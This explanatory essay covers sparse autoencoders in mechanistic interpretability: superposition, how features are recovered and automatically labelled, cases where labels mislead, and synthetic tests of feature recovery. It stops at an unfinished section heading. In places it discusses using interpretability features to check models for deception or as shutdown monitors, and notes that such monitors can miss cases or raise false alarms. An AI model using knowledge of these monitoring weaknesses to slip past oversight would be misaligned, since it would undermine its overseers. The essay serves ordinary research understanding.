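# Can the features recovered from a language model be trusted as descriptions of what it does?

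## What is a feature, and how is one recovered from a model?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. For each prediction it computes a great many intermediate values. Nobody chose what these values should stand for, because an automatic training process set the weights used to compute them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to work out how the model gets from the text to its prediction. Researchers usually break the intermediate values into *features*, parts that each seem to stand for one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script, a mistake in a piece of code or the Golden Gate Bridge.

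Since 2023 the best-known tool for recovering features has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal values by combining a few features from a large set. Researchers have extracted millions of these features from commercial models, and many of them look meaningful. Researchers disagree about whether the model itself uses these features. The answer matters most to people who hope to check a model for deception or other dangerous behaviour by looking inside it.

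### Neurons, directions and superposition

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) keeps a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running total is the *residual stream*. Inside each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, processes each token separately. A *neuron* is one hidden unit in the MLP, and its output is a single number. An *activation* is the whole list of numbers at one layer and one token, in either the residual stream or the MLP.

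An obvious way to look for features is to check which texts make each neuron respond. This sometimes works, though more often in models that process images than in models that process language. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the problem back to a 2013 study of vision networks, in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

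There is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. If you apply any reversible linear transformation to the residual stream's list of numbers, and build the reverse transformation into the weights that read the list, you get the same model with different coordinates.

An activation of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space. A concept might correspond to a *direction* in that space instead of to one of its axes, so researchers look for directions. A well-known precedent comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts work this way in general, so an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, with each weight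 giving the strength of its concept.

According to the *superposition hypothesis*, there are also more such directions than dimensions. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. If directions can overlap a little, a model can store far more concepts than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, others whose directions overlap with it appear slightly present too.

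Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training a tiny network to compress five properties of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the network gains more from representing extra properties than it loses to interference.

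Elhage and colleagues studied a toy model, and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because training can favour them even without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text comes in four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts the token perfectly in A and has to guess among three options in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing in this example is in superposition. In *Open Problems in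 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues leave open whether superposition is fundamentally true of language models or only a useful way to think about them. They add that the strong form of the linear hypothesis, on which every concept is a direction, has turned out to be false for some models.

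Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of "feature" and were not satisfied with any of them. The first was any function of the input, but then the mixture "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat" does. The second was any property that humans understand, which excludes anything a model has learned that humans haven't discovered. They settled for the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that it was slightly circular. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still had no satisfactory formal definition.

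A *model feature* is a property that the model represents and uses, though there may be no definite list of such properties. A *recovered feature* is a unit or direction that some method returns as a candidate model feature. Papers on SAEs often call a recovered feature a *latent*, to avoid assuming that it is a model feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in one activation x, a list of n numbers, and converts it into a *sparse code* z, a much longer list of m numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then uses z to compute an approximation of x.

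The encoder produces the code. Each of its m units takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant, and passes the result through a function f that turns most of these results into zeros:

z = f(Wx + b)

The decoder turns the code back into an activation. Every unit has a direction d of its own in the activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by the value of its unit, plus a constant c:

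x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The full set of directions is the *dictionary*, and each unit together with its direction is one recovered feature. Training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions so as to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large collection of activations (8 billion of them in the study by Bricken and colleagues):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

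The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other term is a sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, which grows with the total amount of activity in the code. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, an SAE with more units than dimensions could copy activations perfectly and separate nothing. The network could also shrink the penalty without changing the output, by making every z tiny and every direction very long. Implementations prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or by multiplying each unit's penalty by the length of its direction.

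The loss has no term for concepts, and none for what the model does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues see the second omission as an advantage, because researchers can later use a feature's effects on the model's output as an independent check that played no part in training. They also defend the use of a simple encoder that makes only one pass over the activation. Finding the best sparse code exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a language model doesn't do it as it runs. A more powerful method might recover information that is in the activation but that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers, so it is a better guide to what the next layer could read.

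Two numbers describe how well the result fits. *L0* is the average number of recovered features active at once. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. Raising λ lowers L0 but makes the reconstruction worse.

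A small example shows which codes the loss favors. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the dictionary contains three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can write the activation (0.6, 0.8) as one unit of the third direction, or as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Both codes reproduce the activation exactly, so the squared error is zero. The L1 penalty is 1 for the single direction and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for the pair, so training favors the single direction.

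Now suppose that the model does keep two separate quantities, one along each axis, and that they happen to take the values 0.6 and 0.8. The loss is still lower when the activation is described by the single diagonal direction, because the loss depends only on the activation and the penalty for describing it, not on how the model produced it. One such activation isn't enough for an SAE to learn the diagonal direction. The two quantities would have to occur together often, in about this proportion. Many things do occur together in real text, and describing them as a combination can then carry a smaller penalty than describing them separately.

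The same example shows *shrinkage*, a known side effect of the penalty in which the SAE systematically underestimates how active its features are. If λ is 0.2, the loss is lowest when the single direction has a value of 0.9 instead of 1, because this adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error but takes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 off the penalty.

Much of the engineering since 2023 has gone into finding better replacements for the function f and the penalty. An encoder that only measured how well an activation lines up with each direction would give the activation (0.6, 0.8) scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

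- *ReLU*, the original choice, turns negative scores into zero, so the encoder has to subtract something to silence the weaker units. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 0, 0 and 0.2, which weakens the surviving unit as well.
- *TopK* keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With K = 1, only the diagonal unit fires, at its full strength of 1.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each unit and lets through, unchanged, only the scores above it. With thresholds of 0.9, the diagonal unit again fires alone at full strength.

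TopK fixes the number of active units at K, so it needs no L1 penalty and therefore avoids shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the study in which OpenAI applied TopK to GPT-4, compared the activation functions at an L0 of 128. For the same reconstruction error, swapping in TopK reconstructions damaged the model's predictions less. But TopK doesn't remove the ambiguity in the hand-worked example. With K = 1 the two-part description isn't available, and with K = 2 both descriptions are allowed and fit equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the one that matches the model.

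SAEs are one of a family of related methods. A *transcoder* has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict a model component's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the model's computation instead of describing a state. A *crosscoder* can read and rebuild the activations of several layers at once, for features that the model spreads over many layers.

### Three things a "feature" can be

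When someone reports a feature for Arabic script, they may mean that it fires on Arabic script, that the model uses it as a variable in its computation, or that it belongs to a set of features that together account for what the model does. Bricken and colleagues set out similar conditions for a useful decomposition, and their Arabic feature illustrates how each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

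Arabic letters occupy well-defined blocks of the standard character set, so Bricken and colleagues could use a program to score how Arabic a token is and test what the feature fires on. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share of active tokens that were Arabic ranged from 25% when the feature was barely on to 98% when it was strongly on. The feature therefore matches Arabic script well, especially when strongly on, but it stayed off for several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. Few concepts can be defined this clearly, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues chose the example.

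None of this shows that the model uses the feature, because Arabic text could leave a recognisable trace in the activations that later layers ignore. To test whether it does, the researchers ran texts through the model up to the MLP, subtracted the feature's contribution, and then ran the rest of the model. The model got worse at predicting Arabic characters and better at predicting full stops, which other scripts also use. When the researchers instead held the feature at its highest observed value, the model generated Arabic text.

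This is stronger evidence of an effect than a correlation, but it doesn't quite show that the model uses this particular feature as a variable. In the two-number example, a push along the diagonal changes both of the model's true quantities at once, and the output would respond in a way that looks sensible. The diagonal would pass such a test even though the model has no variable that corresponds to it.

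To test the whole set of features, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. The loss in performance was 21% of the loss from deleting the MLP's output, so the 4,096 features in their main dictionary recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. A much larger dictionary, of 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. They warned readers to treat these figures very cautiously, because they expected a long tail of rare features in which each further percent takes more features than the last. A high score also wouldn't show that the features are the right ones. Both descriptions of (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct it perfectly, and at most one of them matches the way the model built it.

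In practice, some of these claims can be true when others are false. A recovered feature can have an accurate label but play no role in the computation, or have a strong effect but a misleading label. A set of features can also leave out most of what matters, even if every feature in it is sound. Disputes over SAEs often make no progress because one side has evidence for one of these claims while the other side is attacking a different one.

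### From a one-layer model to Golden Gate Claude

The idea of decomposing data into sparse combinations is much older than language models, and so are many of the algorithms for it. The current work on language models began with two papers in the autumn of 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) appeared in September, and Bricken and colleagues followed in October. Both papers studied small models. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a transformer with only one layer and 512 neurons, and found correspondingly shallow features, such as ones for scripts, DNA sequences, and the word "the" in mathematical prose. Still, when they rated random samples of features and neurons, the features were far easier to interpret. The rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron.

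It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on residual stream activations from halfway through the model. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million live ones.

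One of those was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It fired strongly on references to the bridge and almost nothing else, and weakly on other monuments and San Francisco landmarks. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to photographs of the bridge too, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues then *steered* the model, meaning they changed the feature's value while the model was running. When they held the feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

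Anthropic put a version of this online for 24 hours. In its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the company stressed that it had only turned up one feature inside the model, without instructing it to play a part or training it further. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it told of a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post of 24 May, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reported asking for names for a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

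The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was excellent publicity for interpretability, but it is narrower evidence than it seemed at the time. Strengthening the feature makes the model write about the bridge constantly. In the published experiment, the researchers set the feature far above any level they had seen it reach on its own, and did so in conversations where it would normally be inactive. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence about how the model handles an ordinary question about San Francisco, and weaker evidence about the millions of features that were not demonstrated publicly.

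Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that finding the rest by the same method would take more computing power than training the model had. They also couldn't check whether they were minimising the right loss, because reconstruction and sparsity were stand-ins for what they wanted and nobody had a list of the true features to compare with.

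Other laboratories used SAEs anyway. OpenAI reported a dictionary for GPT-4 in June 2024, Google DeepMind trained SAEs on its open model Gemma 2, and for a while SAEs were nearly the field's default method.

Doubts about SAEs grew from 2025 on. In January of that year, Sharkey and colleagues called SAEs and related methods the leading way to take a model apart, but also listed many practical and conceptual limitations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its focus away from SAEs later that year. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) collects the criticisms made by then. Some concern what a feature fires on. In *feature absorption*, for instance, a feature for words that begin with "e" doesn't fire on "elephant" because a separate elephant feature has taken over that case. Others concern use, since several studies found that SAEs misrepresent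 the model's computation or do worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Others concern whether there is a definite list of features to find, because the results change with the settings and with the random numbers that start the training.

People still use SAEs despite these problems. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, assesses the method on recoverability, interpretability and utility. It cites attempts to strengthen a model's refusals, make a model forget dangerous knowledge and build better search engines.

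## Does a feature respond to what its label says?

An SAE returns numbered features, and somebody has to work out what each one responds to. People can check only a few of the features in a large dictionary by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Researchers who pick features by label to steer or monitor a model depend on those labels being right.

### How automated labelling works

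*Automated labelling* began with neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 after reading texts that activated them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAEs, which works like this:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature fires.
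2. For each feature, choose some short snippets in which it fires, and mark the tokens on which it does. The simplest choice is the snippets with the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues used 40 snippets and also tried sampling from the whole range of strengths.
3. Ask a language model to describe what the marked tokens have in common. The description becomes the label.
4. Give a language model the label and a set of new snippets, and ask it which of them activate the feature.

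The last step produces the *detection* score. In a variant called *fuzzing*, some of the new snippets have the wrong tokens marked, and the model has to pick out the correct markings. In their main comparison, Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 snippets where the feature fired, spread evenly over strong and weak activations, and 100 where it didn't. The scores agreed moderately well with human ratings of the labels (rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing), and the model's labels scored about as well as labels written by a person.

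### What a good score leaves open

EleutherAI, the research group that did most of this work, treats a label as a classifier that predicts when the feature will fire. The label's *recall* is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label. Its *precision* is the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't", and on nothing else. The label "the word *stop*" has perfect recall but poor precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses every case after "won't".

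The standard test hardly measures the label's precision, which is the share of the concept's cases that the feature activates on. This share matters most to anyone who wants to use the feature as a detector, where it is called recall or *sensitivity*.

Here is an example with invented counts. A feature has the label "mentions of coffee", and someone has sorted a million passages of ordinary text by hand:

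| | Mentions coffee | Doesn't mention coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 480 | 20 |
| Feature is silent | 1,520 | 997,980 |

The test takes 100 random passages from the top row, where the feature fires, and 100 from the bottom row, where it is silent. If the testing model recognises every mention of coffee, it will correctly classify about 96 of the first group and nearly all of the second, because only 0.15% of silent passages mention coffee. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, is then about 98%. But the feature fires on only 480 of the 2,000 passages that mention coffee, so its recall of the concept is 24%.

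The test missed the problem because random silent passages are easy to reject. If half of them had been about coffee, the testing model would have been wrong about those 50, and balanced accuracy would have dropped to 73%.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned labels into search patterns, so that a program could compare each label with its feature's activations. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

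Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested sensitivity without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked for ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Most features in a million-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B did well. But of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual examples.

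Eighty-two out of 1,347 is only 6%, but the test was lenient. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that stopped firing when the text was shortened, which excluded 79% of the sample in the largest dictionaries. They also asked for texts similar to each feature's own examples rather than for cases of the concept in its label. A feature that fires only on coffee in cafés could pass with the label "coffee", because the new texts would be about cafés too. Average sensitivity was lower in bigger dictionaries (0.85–0.87 with a million features, compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000).

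Feature absorption produces such gaps. The feature for words beginning with "e" stays off for "elephant" but appears to match its label wherever it does fire. *DECODE* (2026) notes that testing one feature at a time therefore doesn't detect the problem.

Labels can also be wrong about a feature's weak activations. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, for instance, matched Arabic script far less well when it was only weakly active. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples alone were concise and good at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature, but did worse on weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range of activations covered more, though some were too broad to be very useful. If a label is both written from and tested on only strong examples, the test won't detect its errors on weaker ones.

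How much an inaccurate label matters depends on how the feature is used. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, discusses a "code error" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that also fires on many things that aren't code errors. If the feature is turned far up to steer the model, the label may only need to fit the strongest activations. But a system that shut the model down whenever the feature fired would constantly raise false alarms, and with a higher threshold it would miss real errors.

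A label can also fit its feature without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found that 82% of 722 hand-labelled features shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 of them were labelled "plural nouns". Detection scores don't reflect this, because the test doesn't check whether the label fits another feature equally well. Some of the sharing may be harmless, since the 101 features came from 18 different layers and a model could well carry the same information through many layers.

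*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found surprisingly similar scores for trained language models and models with random weights, so a high score doesn't require a trained model.

### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's published examples generalise. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a model that anyone can download, and public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They took the features' automatic labels from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, wrote short texts to see where the features activated, and then used the features to steer the model.

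Tests confirmed the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee, although it missed "ristretto" and "crema". The model normally continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about margaritas, but it wrote about coffee when the feature was turned up. Features for regret, hypothetical phrases and lists also behaved as labelled.

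Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled as being about Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". One for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", ignored the word "coffee" on its own but fired after "cup of", even in a sentence about a cup of poison. A feature labeled as being about climate change fired on more than 96% of all tokens.

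In the "coff" case, the mistake could lie entirely in the label, since the feature fired on a particular piece of a word and steering with it affected that same piece. But someone who chose the feature because of its label would still have been misled, and Ronge and colleagues add that the aim was to find human concepts, not strings of letters.

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between features. Layer 18 had five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each feature, the researchers chose ten terms that should suit it best. The matching feature responded more strongly than the other four to only two of the five lists.

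Steering was erratic too. Turning up a tennis feature a little changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and only turning it up further produced tennis. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model mention coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and the grammar began to get worse at 8. A pigeon feature made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird.

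Ronge and colleagues say that these are examples and that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the share of wrong labels can't be estimated from them. They also fixed the random seed, so a detour such as the one through soccer may partly reflect chance in how the model picked its next word. But they found these failures without having to search millions of features, and nothing in the labels indicated which features would fail.

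### Features for "reasoning"

Labels for abstract behaviour are harder to check than a label like "coffee", and researchers often find candidate features for them by comparing two sets of texts. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to disprove the label "reasoning" for features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They tested the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

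They first inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, such as "wait" or "let", into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features they analysed, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. Others were paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but no longer activated the feature. No feature passed all the tests.

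Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the sparsity penalty. In the earlier example with λ = 0.2, the penalty took 0.1 off the value of an active feature. Real training is more complicated, but suppose that reasoning text adds a cue of strength 1 along one direction and a pattern of the same total strength spread evenly over 100 other directions, all at right angles. Each of those 100 directions gets 1/√100 = 0.1, which the penalty reduces to zero, while the cue is only reduced to 0.9. An SAE can therefore keep a cue such as the word "wait" and lose the reasoning that came with it, even if its dictionary contains every direction required.

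These results don't rule out that the models represent reasoning, or that a group of features could track it together. The standard was strict, since a single feature had to respond to reasoning in every paraphrase, but not to the typical words of reasoning alone. Still, earlier studies had labeled features chosen this way "reasoning", and that label was wrong for the ones that failed.

### When the meaning changes with the dataset

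The feature labels discussed so far failed on texts that researchers wrote or chose to test them. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem just by switching from one ordinary collection of texts to another. They studied neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described events on particular dates, and the sentences from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

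Each of these patterns would have made a convincing label. Across four datasets, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. The top sentences showed a pattern 82% of the time for randomly chosen directions and 80% of the time for neurons, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to geometry. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and neighbouring sentences tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. People's tendency to see patterns adds to the effect.

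The study predates SAEs, whose features should suffer less from this than neurons do. Paulo and colleagues found that their scores changed little when they used another collection of text instead of the SAE's own training text. But the choice of text affects which features a researcher sees at all. In one large dictionary, 15% of the features never fired in 10 million tokens of one collection, while only 1% never fired in another that was closer to the SAE's training data.

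### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders of automated labelling can reply that labels are only hypotheses, which is how Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic described them in their 2024 work on steering. On this view, the method worked as it should in the coffin example, because somebody tested a quick first guess and found it wrong.

Procedures for writing and testing labels have also improved. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model sees both strong and weak activations, and its labels are tested on different articles. The test includes random texts on which the feature doesn't fire, as well as texts on which a similar feature fires but this one doesn't. Two language models each write labels and test the other's. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that closely resemble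 a feature's examples but don't activate it, and revise the label in several rounds. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent considers several explanations at once and designs experiments to decide between them. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without example texts.

Better procedures can fix a bad label, but they can't fix a feature that fails to activate on some cases of its concept for no apparent reason. No short description of such a feature will be accurate, and a good test can only give the description a low score.

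Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by when they fire. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object more generally that you can accurately describe when a feature fires without knowing what would change if you removed it.

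*automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a correct label should cover most of the feature's activations, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output. To test the label "coffee", a researcher would check weak activations as well as strong ones, see whether "coffin" or "tea" also activates the feature, and repeat the tests on more than one kind of text. The researcher would also find passages about coffee without using the feature and count how many of them activate it.

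That last check takes the most work. Bricken and colleagues could do it for Arabic because a program can recognise Arabic letters, but no program can reliably recognise deception. If a concept appears in 0.2% of passages, as coffee does in the invented example, someone would have to read about 100,000 random passages to find 200 cases. A keyword search would be quicker, but a feature that merely responds to the same keywords would then appear to detect the concept much better than it does.

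## Do the methods find the right features when the answer is known?

A recovered feature can have an accurate label even if the model has no such feature. Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, researchers make artificial activations. They choose a set of feature directions, add a few together to make each activation, train an SAE on the results, and compare the directions it learns with the ones they chose.

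These tests favour SAEs in one important way, because the artificial activations satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, meaning each one is a sum of directions. Even so, SAEs often rebuild the activations well from the wrong directions.

### When there is only one right answer

An SAE sees only sums, and has to work out what went into them. Mathematicians call a problem like this *identifiable* if enough data would leave only one answer. (The order of the features and the lengths of their directions never matter.) For the true dictionary to be the only good answer, roughly four things have to hold:

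- Every activation is a sum of fixed directions.
- Few features are active at once, and their directions don't overlap much.
- The features occur in many different combinations. If two of them always occur together in the same proportion, their sum looks exactly like a single feature.
- The dictionary has room for all the features, and the code has room for all those active at once.

In 2003, Donoho and Elad quantified the condition about overlap for a dictionary that is already known. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity between any two of the dictionary's directions, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. If a code uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 directions, any other code that produces the same activation must use more directions. With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five active features.

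SAEs for large models usually have dozens or hundreds of features active. A unique answer is still possible, because the theorem covers the worst case. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a result that allows more active features. Under it, the true dictionary is locally identifiable with on the order of 1/μ² features active, or about 100 here. "Locally" means that no small change to the dictionary would improve it, but a very different dictionary might still do better. Nobody knows μ for a real model, so nobody can check whether either result applies. Even where a unique answer exists, finding it is computationally intractable in general.

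*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out the best solution for a simplified SAE and shows that it generally fails to recover the true features. In one example, three features share two dimensions. Feature A points along the first axis, while B and C point in opposite directions along the second. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The SAE assigns 0.5 to A, 0.2 to B and zero to C. This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it misses C and makes B, the strongest feature, look weaker than A.

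It's not clear that this is a flaw in the SAE. After B and C cancel, the activation is identical to one in which B has a strength of 0.2 and C is absent, so the model's next layer couldn't distinguish the two cases either.

Such cancellations are rare if the features are rare. Cui and colleagues proved that as the chance of each feature being present approaches zero, the best SAE recovers every feature exactly, because two features almost never occur together. If the SAE also has exactly as many units as there are features, no other solution is as good. The proofs assume that the features are independent and equally common, that the encoder and decoder share their weights, and that there is no sparsity penalty.

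Cui and colleagues propose changing the squared error so that mistakes count less in the coordinates of the activation where many features interfere. Researchers can't measure this interference in a real model, so they use variance as a stand-in and give more weight to coordinates that vary more. On artificial data, the reweighted SAE came closer to the true feature values when the features were fairly common. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, reweighting raised the average label score by 3.8 percentage points. The Pythia result is weaker evidence, because a feature can be easy to label even if the model doesn't use it.

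### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In a larger test of recovery, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, chosen independently and with varying strengths. Every SAE had 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

The four types of SAE tested were TopK, JumpReLU, *BatchTopK* and *Matryoshka*. BatchTopK keeps the strongest values across a whole batch of activations, so one activation can use more units than another. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small part of its dictionary, then with larger and larger parts.

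In one setting, every feature appeared in 0.625% of the activations. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary.

In the other setting, the features' frequencies were more like those in real text. The most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly the common ones, as one theory of SAE training predicts.

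A rough calculation shows how a wrong dictionary can fit so well. For any point in 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically accounts for about 12% of the squared length. If you subtract that part and repeat the process on what remains, then after 20 directions about 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of the original squared length is left. So 20 of these directions can approximate almost any point, whether or not they had any part in producing it. An SAE's simple encoder can't search this thoroughly, but it can reach 0.67 without doing so.

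Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't recommend TopK on this basis, because it showed no such advantage in their experiment on a real model.

The low recovery figures in the realistic setting weight every feature equally, however rare it is. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. If TopK had found exactly the most common features, it would have found nearly all the features present in a typical activation. That would be good enough for a rough summary of the model, but much less useful for finding a rare and dangerous behaviour.

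The features in this experiment were also independent, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, and correlations do cause errors of their own. But this test was unusually hard because twenty random directions in 100 dimensions interfere with one another a great deal. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, about 460 features of similar strength would have to be active at once to interfere as much. The 7–9% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of features an SAE recovers from a real model. The experiment is better evidence that explained variance doesn't measure feature recovery, since on the realistic data it was about the same for an SAE that recovered 43% of the features and one that recovered 7%.

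### Why "starts with s" stays off for "snake"

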